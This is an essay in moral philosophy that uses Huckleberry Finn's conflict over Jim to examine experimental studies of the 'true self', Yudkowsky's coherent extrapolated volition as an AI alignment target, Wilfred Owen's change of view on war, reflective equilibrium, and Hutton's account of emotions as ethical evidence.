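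To compare JoJo with Huck, the study used four stories about Tom, a proud racist who believes he has a duty to humiliate people who aren't white. In two, he learned this from his parents' community on an isolated island in Louisiana. In the other two, he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone, and chose racism as an adult. When he sees that a black man has fallen in the street, he either spits on him or, against his own moral beliefs, helps him up. Between 83 and 85 people read each story.

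For spitting, participants rated the Tom from New Orleans 6.68 out of 7 for blame and the Tom from the island 5.40. For helping, they rated the Tom from New Orleans 4.28 for praise and the Tom from the island 5.40. They treated a racist upbringing as a partial excuse for the bad act, but as a reason to give more praise for the good one. Arpaly argued that if moral mistakes excuse people, they should also take away credit. The participants evidently disagreed, though that doesn't show they were right.

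Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people were allowing for how hard it can be to see the right thing to do. They compare the Tom from the island to someone who has learned since childhood that the duck-rabbit drawing is a duck. We don't expect that person to see the rabbit, and we are impressed if he does. Similarly, it is hard for this Tom to see that he should help, so people forgive him for missing it and admire him for getting it right.

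This fits the numbers, but it may not apply to Huck, who helps Jim without seeing that he should, or at least without realising that he sees it. The stories also leave out Tom's motive. Participants could have supposed that he felt sorry for the man, or that he was beginning to doubt what he had learned on the island. That doubt would make him less like Huck.

In a post for Oxford University Press (2015), Shoemaker wrote that he and Faraci had studied this several times and always got the same results. He seems to have meant that a bad upbringing excuses wrongdoing a little without reducing praise, since he said that only some of the studies found *more* praise. When Faraci and Shoemaker ran the four stories again with 307 people, the bad upbringing still reduced blame but raised praise only slightly, and the Tom from the island received an average praise rating of 4.9 for helping.

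This time they also asked whether what Tom did expressed his true self. Participants thought spitting expressed it less if he had learned racism as a child, but they didn't think this about helping. Statistically, these answers accounted for part of the pattern in praise and blame. This is a slight problem for the difficulty explanation, since Faraci and Shoemaker had meant both Toms to have the same deep self. But people may first decide how much to blame Tom and then describe his true self to match.

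Faraci and Shoemaker also doubt that people always look for a good self underneath. In a well-known experiment by Knobe, a company chairman doesn't care how a new policy will affect the environment. If the policy harms the environment, people say he harmed it intentionally, but if the policy helps, they don't say he helped it intentionally. They don't seem to assume that he is good at heart. Faraci and Shoemaker propose that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when they can easily blame something outside him, such as a childhood on a racist island. The chairman has no such excuse, and neither does the Tom who chose racism for himself.

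### Whose values?

A slaveholding neighbour who heard Huck's whole story might say that the boy was sound at heart, that the real Huck wrote to Miss Watson, and that bad company on the river made him tear up the letter. Most modern readers think the real Huck tore it up, though they and the neighbour could agree about everything he thought and felt that day. If both are judging as the participants in these experiments did, each takes one side of Huck to be his true self because they approve of it.

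The habit extends beyond people. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of an academic paper with a lot of pointless material and one valuable idea. Readers tend to think the valuable idea is what the paper really is. This makes it less likely that people who see a good Huck under the bad one are detecting something about his mind.

There may still be something to detect, because how deep a motive is and how well it fits with a person's other motives are questions about her psychology. The participants couldn't investigate them, because the stories were only a few sentences long. They knew that Christian Mark ran a seminar and was attracted to men, but not what he would give up for his faith or for a man he loved. They may have relied on their own values because they had so little other information, whereas readers of Twain's novel know far more about Huck.

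They may still be biased, and so may philosophers when they test a theory of the self by asking whether it gives the right answer about Huck. Nearly all of them are glad that he saved Jim, so a theory that counts his sympathy as his self will seem correct for reasons that have little to do with his psychology. A fairer test would include people whose deep motives are bad.

Suppose that humanist Mark's distaste for gay couples goes back to his childhood. It affects whom he befriends and what he notices in a crowded room, and it has survived years of effort to get rid of it. His tolerance is sincere, but he picked it up at university, and it has changed little in his life apart from his opinions and the seminar he teaches. By the standards of depth and fit, the distaste is more his own than the tolerance. Anyone who thinks Huck's sympathy is the real Huck because it is deep and fits the rest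 of him should be willing to say the same about Mark's distaste. Liberals who would rather say that the real Mark is the one who teaches the seminar need a reason, other than their own approval, to deny that the real Huck is the one who knelt down to pray.

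## Fred, Huckleberry Finn and coherent extrapolated volition

An AI built to do what people really want will have to act on one side of a divided person or the other, so its builders can't leave open which side is the real one, as philosophers can. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested how the AI might choose. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was planning for an AI so capable that its first instructions could shape the whole future. He didn't trust anyone, himself included, to write the correct moral principles into it. Slavery once seemed normal to people who lived with it, and he expected some of our own practices to horrify our descendants.

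### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky starts from the difference between what a person decides and what he wants. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is to take box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who handed him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

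To extrapolate Fred's volition, an AI would start with a model of his mind, change it in certain ways, and predict what the changed Fred would choose. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, it would do this for everyone alive and act on what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". CEV also requires the AI to extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they would want it to.

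The word "coherent" is easy to misread. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that a person's extrapolated wishes need not be coherent. In his account, the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep people's options open elsewhere.

Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation hard to act on. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain if he didn't get the banana but wouldn't want it once he had it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, he couldn't understand it.

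Huck's wishes about Jim have a lot of spread, since a few words Jim calls after the canoe are enough to weaken Huck's resolve. They also show muddle, which Yudkowsky describes as "damned if you do and damned if you don't". After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

Distance is harder to judge, because Yudkowsky measures it from the person's actual decision, and it isn't clear what Huck's was. Fred decides on box A and asks for it, whereas Huck decides to tell on Jim and then lies to protect him. If asked at the time what he really wanted, Huck would probably have said he wanted the strength to do right, so the short-distance answer seems to be that he wants to report Jim. A Huck who rejects slavery is further away, because reaching that view would take a good deal of education and argument.

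### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky tells another story about Fred that is much closer to Huck's. Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve, but he consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that an AI wouldn't be helping Fred if it killed Steve for him.

In Yudkowsky's harder version of the case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people and someone needs to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up this reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but the AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned this. When the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, this Fred is horrified that he ever wanted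 to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Most people will agree with him about Fred. But an AI could follow much the same steps with Huck:

| | Fred | Huck |
|---|---|---|
| Principle he accepts | Hatred is no reason to kill | People should return runaway slaves |
| Feeling that conflicts with it | Hatred of Steve | Sympathy for Jim |
| What he thinks of the feeling | He hopes to outgrow it | He calls it weakness and blames his upbringing |
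| What he would do without it | Spare Steve | Turn Jim in |
| How he would then see his earlier self | With horror | With shame |

The AI drops Fred's hatred because Fred disowns it, not because hatred is bad. By the same reasoning, the AI should drop Huck's sympathy, because Huck disowns it.

One important difference is that Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred gets stronger as he grows up, while Huck's wish to be rid of his weakness apparently doesn't. After the lie, Huck gives up trying to do right, and by chapter 31 he would rather go to hell than betray Jim. An AI that could predict this would have a reason to treat Fred's hatred and Huck's sympathy differently. But Huck changes while he is living with Jim, and he stops fighting his sympathy without ever coming to think it is good.

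Yudkowsky considers a simple remedy, building an AI that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. He rejects it because someone would first have to decide that compassion is good and hatred bad. He would rather have the AI extrapolate people's own decisions about this, as part of their wish to be better. For most people the result would probably be the same, since they would rather be kind than hateful, but Huck has decided that his kindness to Jim is one of his faults.

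### Huck, one clause at a time

If an AI extrapolates only Huck's volition, starting from the moment he pushes off in the canoe, the conclusion it should reach depends on which clause of coherent extrapolated volition it applies.

The "knew more" clause works best when a judgment depends on a mistake of fact, as Huck's does in chapter 31. By the time he writes to Miss Watson, she has been dead for several weeks and has freed Jim in her will. If Huck knew that, he would have no reason to send the letter, just as a better-informed Fred would have no reason to take box A. This very short extrapolation gives the right answer, but it doesn't change Huck's mind about slavery. He would leave Jim alone because Jim's owner had freed him.

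On the raft, Huck's mistakes are larger. He thinks it unnatural that Jim loves his family as much as white people love theirs, and he treats Jim as an exception. An AI could show him thousands of other enslaved families who feel the same, which might make him doubt that anyone could own Jim's children. But it might not, because Huck already knows what will happen to Jim if the men catch him, and he doesn't count it as a reason not to turn him in. Facts about what slaves suffer are likely to change his judgment only if he already thinks their suffering matters.

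**Thought faster.** Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. The clause covers thinking better as well as faster, but either way Huck has to start from the reasons he has. All the reasons he can state are for telling on Jim, and he has looked for a loophole without finding one. If he only thought faster, he might reach the same conclusion sooner and with more confidence, though if he also thought better, he might ask why property should matter more than standing by a friend.

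In chapter 31, Huck's decision even depends on when he stops thinking. His first thoughts lead him to write the letter, but he thinks a little longer, about the trip down the river, and tears it up. An AI that stopped extrapolating before he thought about the trip would conclude that he wanted to turn Jim in.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement from an online reference work, is more promising for Jim. In this version people would consider all the arguments, so Huck would finally hear the abolitionists' case. But Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds that an AI should distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds, using conditions that the people themselves would endorse. This is meant to exclude tricks, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. Huck might count abolitionist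 arguments as tricks too, because he has learned that wicked people make them and that listening is dangerous.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" is probably the one most likely to get Jim caught. Huck regrets that nobody started him properly as a child. The person he wishes he were seems to be a respectable boy who would have told the slave hunters the truth and felt good about it. If the AI made Huck more like that boy, it would remove the weakness that saves Jim.

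Huck's real wish is to be *good*, and he is just mistaken about what good people do, but the AI can't look that up. When a reader suggests that the AI might listen to the wisest people, Yudkowsky replies that it would have to learn what "wiser" means from people's own judgments of wisdom. In the same way, the AI would have to begin with Huck's idea of a good boy and could improve on it only as far as the other clauses allowed.

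Arbital replaces this clause with greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. It gives the example of someone who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Huck's printout would show affection and gratitude where he had seen only weakness. He might then think more highly of the feeling, or he might decide that he had let himself grow too fond of a slave.

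More self-control would help him act on whichever conclusion he reached. Arbital leaves open the further question of which parts of a person ought to control which others. Huck turns Jim in if his judgment controls his sympathy, but not if his sympathy controls his judgment. But a general rule in favour of sympathy would also have Bennett's mother keep her sick child from the doctor.

Yudkowsky includes the condition that we "had grown up farther together" because he wants the AI to predict how people would influence one another, including how company makes them nicer, rather than model each person in isolation. Huck's conclusions would depend a lot on his company. A few more years on the raft with Jim might teach him that slavery is wrong, but he might lose his doubts about it if he spent those years with Miss Watson and Tom Sawyer.

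Yudkowsky means humanity as a whole, so Huck would grow up with Jim, the slaveholders and the abolitionists, but it is unclear on what terms. Twain grew up among black children and liked them, but both sides knew a line separated them. If the AI kept that line in its model because people really lived that way, growing up together for longer might not help much.

Under the clause "**extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated**", the AI should take into account only the desires and parts of a person's character that he would want it to. In the canoe, Huck would presumably tell it to ignore his reluctance to betray Jim. But later, just after he sees the mob with the two swindlers, he complains that a person's conscience takes up more room than the rest of his insides and is no good anyway, and says he would poison a dog that had no more sense than a conscience does. An AI that took him at his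 word that evening would leave out his conscience and keep his sympathy.

The phrase "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself once it has worked out what people want. If the AI had misjudged Huck, his extrapolated self might correct it. But if that self had already lost Huck's sympathy, it might not see anything to correct.

### The order of the steps

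The last possibility shows why it matters which change comes first. Take two of them, learning more about slavery and becoming more the person he wishes he were:

| Order | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Learns, then becomes who he wishes | Huck doubts that anyone can own Jim, and no longer thinks his sympathy is a weakness | He wishes he were braver about protecting Jim, and becomes so |
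| Becomes who he wishes, then learns | Huck has lost his reluctance and is ready to report Jim | He learns how slaves suffer, finds it sad, and still thinks they belong to their owners |

Neither result is certain. Huck might learn a great deal and stay as he was, or the facts might be enough to move him even without his sympathy. But if he needs the sympathy to see why the facts matter, an AI that removed it first couldn't correct the mistake by teaching him afterwards.

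Yudkowsky's text gives some support both to disowning desires before learning more and to learning more first. He says that the AI should ask whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it asks what sort of AI Fred's extrapolated volition would want, which suggests that people disown things early. Elsewhere he says that people can ask what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then let those wiser selves define wisdom again. They can't start by asking how they would define "flongy" if they were flongier, because they would already need a definition. On this second account, Huck would learn before he decided what to change about himself, which is better for Jim.

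Yudkowsky would also let the AI try a second order of evaluation if people's wishes didn't cohere under the first. This wouldn't necessarily help Huck, because if the first order produced a cruel answer that everyone agreed on, the AI would have no reason to try the second.

Readers of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, disagreed about whether the order in which someone learns things should matter. One pointed out that people interpret what they learn later in the light of what they learned earlier. He compared this to a taste for beer. Someone who doesn't like beer has no reason to make himself like it, but would be glad if he did. He could be content either way, and his history determines which way he ends up. Another reader replied that such differences arise only because people don't finish thinking, and that someone who reasoned properly would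 revise his earlier beliefs in the light of later ones and reach the same conclusions in any order.

That seems right about beliefs, but sympathy isn't only a belief. A man who has given up smoking remembers that he used to crave cigarettes, and he doesn't want the craving back. A Huck who had got rid of his pity for Jim could likewise know everything about it and not want it back.

### Whether Huck has reflected at all

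Yudkowsky has a good reply, which is that if Huck's judgment is worse than his sympathy, it is because he has hardly reflected. Huck inherited his better judgment and has never asked whether slavery is wrong. Under CEV, an AI wouldn't obey such a judgment but would work out what Huck would think after much more reflection. An AI that helped Huck turn Jim in because he had resolved to do it would be following his decision, like someone who hands Fred box A. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people far enough to find what he calls their "gasp of horrified realization" at practices they now accept, and he gives slavery as an example.

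This is enough to show that Huck doesn't refute CEV. He has never heard an abolitionist argument, so his judgment is poor evidence of what he would think if he had heard all of them. But the reply assumes that more reflection would usually lead people away from cruel principles, and some people have reflected for years without giving theirs up.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle discussed the view of some of his contemporaries that slavery was unjust, and concluded that some people are slaves by nature. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, knew the abolitionists' case well and told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". Jonathan Edwards worked out his doctrine of hell over decades and apparently lost whatever pity might have made him doubt it. These men had examined their views and stood by them, so their judgments were reflective in a way that Huck's is not.

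A defender of CEV can say that Aristotle, Calhoun and Edwards would each have changed his mind if he had known more. This is quite plausible for Aristotle, who thought natural slaves couldn't deliberate for themselves. Calhoun owned slaves, and better self-knowledge might have shown him how much that affected his reasoning. If Edwards was wrong about God, learning the facts alone might have corrected him. Nobody has ever reflected for as long, or with as much knowledge, as Yudkowsky has in mind, so these failures don't show that such reflection would fail.

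But this also makes the defence very hard to test, because whenever someone thinks hard and stays wrong, a defender can say that he should have thought for longer. Longer reflection also leads to wishes further from the ones that the people the AI is supposed to help have now, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to be more cautious about acting on such distant wishes.

Yudkowsky himself describes people who think carefully without becoming any kinder. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligent AI. They have studied evolutionary psychology and decision theory, double-check their work, and fear making a moral mistake they can't see. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to make women subordinate to men. Yudkowsky argues that even they should choose something like CEV. They wouldn't trust an American atheist to write his own values into an AI, so they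 would advise him to extrapolate beyond his present self, and they should take the same advice. In the story they agree to CEV because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam. This is a fair argument for adopting the procedure, but it also shows that a person can have most of the intellectual virtues, including moral caution, and still have terrible values.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich explains how this can happen, in a passage reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV* (2012). A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke can also evaluate that wish, and either endorse it or decide that he cares more about smoking. Philosophers have tended to treat the highest of these levels as the true self. Stanovich thinks no level deserves this status, and compares the mind to a boat with some rotten planks that the crew must repair at sea. They have to stand on some planks while they replace others, and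 the ones they stand on may be rotten. Harmful ideas picked up from other people can distort a person's higher-level judgments too. Huck, for example, relies on his belief in slavery when he tries to correct his sympathy.

CEV faces a further difficulty if it is also a theory of what "right" means. According to Arbital, a person who asks what is right is in effect asking what his own extrapolated self would want. Suppose that Huck's extrapolated self would want to return Jim. Then turning Jim in would be right in Huck's sense, and Huck would have been correct to think that his lie was wrong. Modern readers could still say that the lie was right in *their* sense. But Arpaly thinks that a slave owner and an abolitionist can mean the same thing by "wrong" when they disagree about whether slavery is wrong. Under this theory, they would mean the same thing only if their extrapolations agreed.

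### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky didn't expect the extrapolation to be perfect, and he suggested several ways to limit the damage. The more distant, muddled or unpredictable a wish is, the more cautious the AI should be about acting on it. It should be much more cautious about "do this" than about "don't do that". For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

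This safeguard gives more power to whichever Huck says "no", so it could either help or hurt Jim. If Huck asked for help in turning Jim in, a distant Huck who had learned better could object that he would regret it. But a distant Huck who had become respectable would object to helping Jim escape. It is also not always obvious what counts as a "no". Freeing a slave could be seen as a large change that needs wide agreement, or as a way of preventing the next whipping.

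Yudkowsky says that if the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem for later, ask a programmer, or shut down safely rather than guess. That is sensible when waiting does little harm, but Huck had to decide at once because the men with guns on the river were already within calling distance.

He also wanted a wish to carry more weight if people support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Huck's reluctance is certainly strong. But the AI would be weighing *extrapolated* wishes, so the strength of his sympathy would count only if he still felt it after becoming the person he wished he were. Slaveholders like Calhoun also had both strong feelings and a settled philosophy.

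These rules would do more for Jim through his own wishes than through Huck's. CEV extrapolates the volition of everyone alive, which would include Jim and every other slave. They would have opposed slavery very strongly and clearly. If Yudkowsky's rules worked as he hoped, their opposition might have been decisive even if most white Missourians disagreed. This is an advantage over relying on one boy's conscience, but it depends on the programmers including people like Jim, and programmers from Huck's town might not have done so.

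Arbital discusses the possibility that most people would turn out badly even after extrapolation. In its example, 90 percent of humanity would happily allow the enslavement of artificial beings, as long as they themselves were among the owners. It suggests extrapolating the people who contributed to the project separately and letting them accept or reject the overall result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. That could help if the contributors were better than the majority, but slaveholding contributors might reject a result that freed their slaves.

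The same worry applies to what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether the AI should go ahead. He points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them. A judge from 1800 might therefore have prevented a much better world, although without a judge nobody would have a chance to prevent a terrible one.

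Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added that he had doubts about some of these rules. He thought the weighting of "yes" and "no" was better suited to a world people might choose to live in than to the AI's starting instructions. Including the rules from the start might make it too hard for people to agree on better ones. He left open whether any of the original rules would survive, and joked that he might abandon CEV altogether in 2005.

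### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky came to see CEV as something for much later, though he didn't abandon it. The Arbital page describes it as an ideal target for people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals. It recommends that a first AI do some limited task, and that its builders consider CEV for a second. In a signed note from 2023, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for ordinary humans to try to implement at all, however long they deliberated.

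He wrote the note in response to Thomas Cederborg, who had found a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes. Suppose that everyone bargains over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything. If 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for the rest, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, the others might give them almost anything to avoid that 1 percent chance. Cederborg (2025) has since argued in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the problem affects any AI whose goal is to do what a group wants.

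Other people now use "CEV" more loosely, for what one person would want after ideal reflection. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that most people's CEV would be fairly good, including that of people we think of as evil. He thinks dictators do terrible things largely because they have to in order to stay in power. If Putin were secure and could learn anything he liked and make himself wiser, Habryka thinks he would probably want a world full of flourishing people. Habryka claims only that human beings share enough to make this likely, not that all minds would converge on the same values.

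Many readers disagreed. One imagined a religious zealot who wants people to burn in hell. Habryka expected the zealot to lose this wish once he learned the truth about religion, but the reader replied that by then he might see hell as part of what justice requires. Another reader described someone who hates a man called Bob so much that no amount of Bob's suffering is enough. Habryka answered that this looks more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse on reflection. The reader replied that such a person might realise, on reflection, that letting go of his hatred would reduce Bob's suffering, and might therefore make sure that his reflection couldn't remove it. Fred's story ends differently because Fred wants to stop hating. Other readers doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all.

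Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as the main things that might survive a long reflection. Neither describes Huck's neighbours very well. Mrs Phelps is a kind woman, but when she is told that an explosion has killed a black man, she says it is lucky that nobody was hurt. She seems to have ordinary good feelings and a bad view about who should receive them. Huck's case raises the question of whether people's kindness would survive reflection, while this debate is mostly about whether their cruelty would.

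In the discussion on LessWrong in May, some readers also considered whether people would protect their present values from change. One thought that religious people might do so to avoid ever losing their faith. He wanted a milder safeguard for himself, which would require his wiser future self to persuade his present self before making certain changes. He added that if he had been an ancient Roman, he would have wanted to keep open the option of abolishing slavery, however strange it seemed to him. Huck probably wouldn't have been so careful. If someone had offered to fix his values just after he finished the letter to Miss Watson, before he started thinking about the raft, he might well have agreed.

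## Wilfred Owen, and feeling as evidence for extrapolation

Huck's sympathy keeps him from betraying Jim, but it never changes his mind about slavery. Bennett thought that the English poet Wilfred Owen, who fought in the First World War, had done better. In Bennett's account, what Owen saw in France made him unable to keep believing that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett admitted that he couldn't document this change of conscience in detail. Owen's letters and poems document much of it, though the change was smaller than Bennett supposed.

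### How Owen changed his mind

The principle is a line by the Roman poet Horace, *dulce et decorum est pro patria mori*. Owen was teaching English in France when war broke out in 1914, and he soon wrote a ballad on Horace's theme. In it he wrote that living in peace is sweet, but that it is "sweeter still and far more meet" to die in war for brothers (Walsh 2014, *A History of the First World War in 100 Moments*). But that December, in a letter reprinted in *Poems of the First World War*, he told his mother that although newspaper articles about young men shirking their duty made him ashamed, his life was worth more to Englishmen than his death. He joined the army in October 1915, after telling her that he now intensely wanted to fight.

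Owen reached the front in January 1917. The London Review of Books' *Selected Letters of Wilfred Owen* describes how his confidence changed. On the eve of his first offensive he wrote that he couldn't "be in a righter place", and in his next letter he said that he had suffered "seventh hell". On 4 February he described the dead, whom nobody could bury and who sat outside the dug-outs day and night. "In poetry we call them the most glorious," he wrote, adding that coming back a week later to find them still sitting there was what sapped the "soldierly spirit".

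In April, after a shell blast at Savy Wood, Owen lay semi-conscious in a crater with the remains of a friend. Doctors diagnosed shell shock on 1 May, according to the First World War Poetry Digital Archive's *The Wilfred Owen Collection*, and the army sent him to Craiglockhart War Hospital in Edinburgh. There he met the poet Siegfried Sassoon, who had publicly protested against the war. In October Owen drafted *Dulce et Decorum Est*, and Sassoon marked up the manuscript. In the poem, Owen watches a soldier choke because he was too slow to put on his gas mask. Owen sees him again in every dream, and says that anyone who shared those dreams would stop repeating Horace's "old Lie" to children.

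Sassoon's influence makes it harder to say how much of the change was due to horror alone. But Owen wrote the letter about the unburied dead six months before they became friends, so his revulsion came first, and Sassoon probably helped him work out what to make of it.

Bennett overstates when he calls the later Owen "a virtual pacifist". Owen did call himself "a conscientious objector with a very seared conscience" in May 1917, as Roberts reports in *Wilfred Owen's Psychological/Spiritual Journey*. But in October, the month of the poem, he wrote that he hated "washy pacifists" and wanted a reputation for gallantry before he declared his principles. He went back to the front in September 1918. On 1 October he captured a machine gun and turned it on the Germans, which earned him the Military Cross. He told his mother he had come out to help "these boys", by leading them and by watching their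 sufferings so that he could speak for them. A German bullet killed him on 4 November, a week before the armistice.

Owen is therefore nearly Huck's opposite, since he gave up his principle and went on fighting, while Huck keeps his principle and acts against it. But Owen kept part of the view in his 1914 ballad, and his poem "Greater Love" still honours soldiers who die for their friends. He could no longer accept the patriotic version, especially from civilians who had never seen such a death.

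Owen's feelings also dulled. On 10 October he told Sassoon that his senses were "charred". Roberts concludes that killing had destroyed the old Owen, but a few letters are thin evidence for that, and Owen was still planning to speak up for his soldiers. Even if he had gone numb, he had already written down what he thought while he could still feel it.

### How much a feeling can refute

Bennett takes from Owen the lesson that people should test their principles against their sympathies. We can see that Huck should have done this because we think his principles were bad, but nobody can coherently say that about their own principles. Bennett compares this difficulty to one about belief, where I can't call any particular belief of mine false, yet I can be sure that some of them are. So he tries to keep his morality open to change, and he thinks it would improve if it changed in ways he would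 be glad of afterwards.

Being glad of a change afterwards is a weak test of whether it was for the better. The saints in Jonathan Edwards's heaven are glad to feel no pity for the damned, and a Huck who had become respectable would be glad to have got over his sympathy for Jim. Bennett says that sympathy shouldn't always override principles and that the pressures on his own principles must be "valid", but he doesn't explain how to recognise a valid pressure.

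Owen's case suggests part of an answer. Horace says that dying for one's country is both sweet and fitting. Horror at a gas attack is excellent evidence against the first claim, because it is a response to what such a death is like. It is weaker evidence against the second, since a horrible death may still be worth risking, as Owen presumably thought when he went back. Similarly, in Bennett's own example, a soldier's horror at what happens in a just war is evidence of the harm the war does, but not of what would happen if his side refused to fight.

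Huck's sympathy bears more directly on his principle. The rule that people should return runaway slaves takes no account of what will happen to the slave, which is what Huck is responding to. A defender of the rule could still claim that Jim's suffering matters less than Miss Watson's property, but would have to argue for it.

Bennett also thinks sympathy is worth keeping even when it can't change anything. He cites "Insensibility", in which Owen calls soldiers happy if they can let their veins run cold before they are killed. Owen says these men have cut themselves off from whatever moans or mourns in other people, but he doesn't say they will behave any worse than the others. An AI that removed painful feelings from its model of a person because they served no purpose would make that person happy in Owen's sense.

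### Calm, confident and wrong

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting principles to fit particular judgments and judgments to fit principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Suppose a woman believes that people should always keep their promises, but also thinks it would be fine to miss a promised lunch to take an injured stranger to hospital. She can amend the principle or give up the judgment. In the version Rawls favoured, she should also consider other principles, the arguments for and against them, and whatever else she knows about people and the world. She reaches equilibrium when all of this fits together, though every part remains open to revision.

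Rawls let only *considered* judgments into the process, meaning those people make in conditions where the usual excuses for a mistake don't apply. In a passage that the philosopher Edward quotes, Rawls says we may discard judgments made with hesitation or little confidence, and leave aside those made when we are "upset or frightened" or stand to gain.

Rawls's advice to rely on the judgments we make when calm and confident is reasonable for a judge or a referee, but it would serve Huck badly. He is sick and unsure as he paddles away from the raft, and he is calmest just after deciding to betray Jim. Following the advice would keep the rule about runaway slaves and discard nearly everything that favors Jim. It would help Jim more in chapter 31, where Huck writes the letter to Miss Watson because he is terrified of hell, so Rawls could set that decision aside too.

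Owen's case shows how a defender of the filter might reply. Rawls excludes judgments people make while upset, but not what they later conclude about the things that upset them. In the crater at Savy Wood, Owen was in no state to judge anything. By October he was at Craiglockhart, where Walsh says he had four months of calm and fulfilment, and he could think about what he had seen. On this view, upset people should wait until they are calm before they judge, but they can still draw on what upset them. That is fair as long as they remember what was so upsetting. It doesn't help someone who has to decide at once, or whose calm comes from having stopped caring.

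Other philosophers think the filter excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who feels somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in that feeling. If he leaves out his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones most likely to improve his views. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that the filter should be dropped because it can exclude valuable judgments and make the method less able to change people's minds. The filter is also unnecessary, because a person can take her fear or partiality into account when she weighs the judgment against everything else.

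Critics on the other side think the filter lets too much in. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could calmly and confidently believe that morality requires occasional random killing. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that such a belief is very unlikely to survive, because it would have to fit with everything else the person thinks and stand up to discussion with others. Their reply is convincing about random killing but less so about slavery, which fitted well with most of what Huck's neighbours believed. Huck's case supports both complaints to some extent, since the filter would exclude his sympathy and admit his principle.

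### Shame as a warning sign

David Hume had a gentler way of dealing with unruly feelings. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, explains that he compared moral feelings to eyesight. People learn to correct for common optical illusions without ignoring everything they see, and they can correct their passions by reflection in a similar way.

Hutton's *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge* (2025) tries to say which feelings need correcting. Hutton argues that people can learn what is right from their emotions, even if those emotions are often mistaken, provided they notice the signs that something is wrong. One sign is another emotion about the first, such as embarrassment at being indignant. Others are a feeling of doubt, a clash with what the person already believes, and a mood that makes no sense, such as irritability caused by a neighbour's lawnmower. On Hutton's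 view, when such a sign is present, the person should not base a belief on the emotion.

Hutton illustrates this with a woman called Amina, who has 1,000 ethical emotions, of which 800 fit the facts. Indignation, for example, fits if the act really was wrong. Amina is embarrassed or ashamed about 200 of her emotions, of which 160 don't fit and 40 do. If she ignores those, 760 of the remaining 800 fit, so she is right 95 percent of the time instead of 80. If she also ignores the ones she feels doubtful about, 752 of the remaining 760 fit, or about 99 percent.

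These numbers are invented, and Hutton says it is an empirical question whether anyone's emotions come with enough warning signs. The example is also favorable to Amina, because she is ashamed of 80 percent of her emotions that don't fit but only 5 percent of those that do. She is therefore sixteen times as likely to be ashamed of an emotion that doesn't fit as of one that does.

Huck's sympathy has most of Hutton's warning signs. He is ashamed of it and unsure about it, and it conflicts with what he believes. Suppose that Huck also starts with 800 emotions that fit and 200 that don't, but his town has taught him to be ashamed of the wrong things, so he is ashamed of half of the first group and only a fifth of the second. If he ignored the emotions he is ashamed of, he would keep 400 that fit and 160 that don't, so he would be right 71 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

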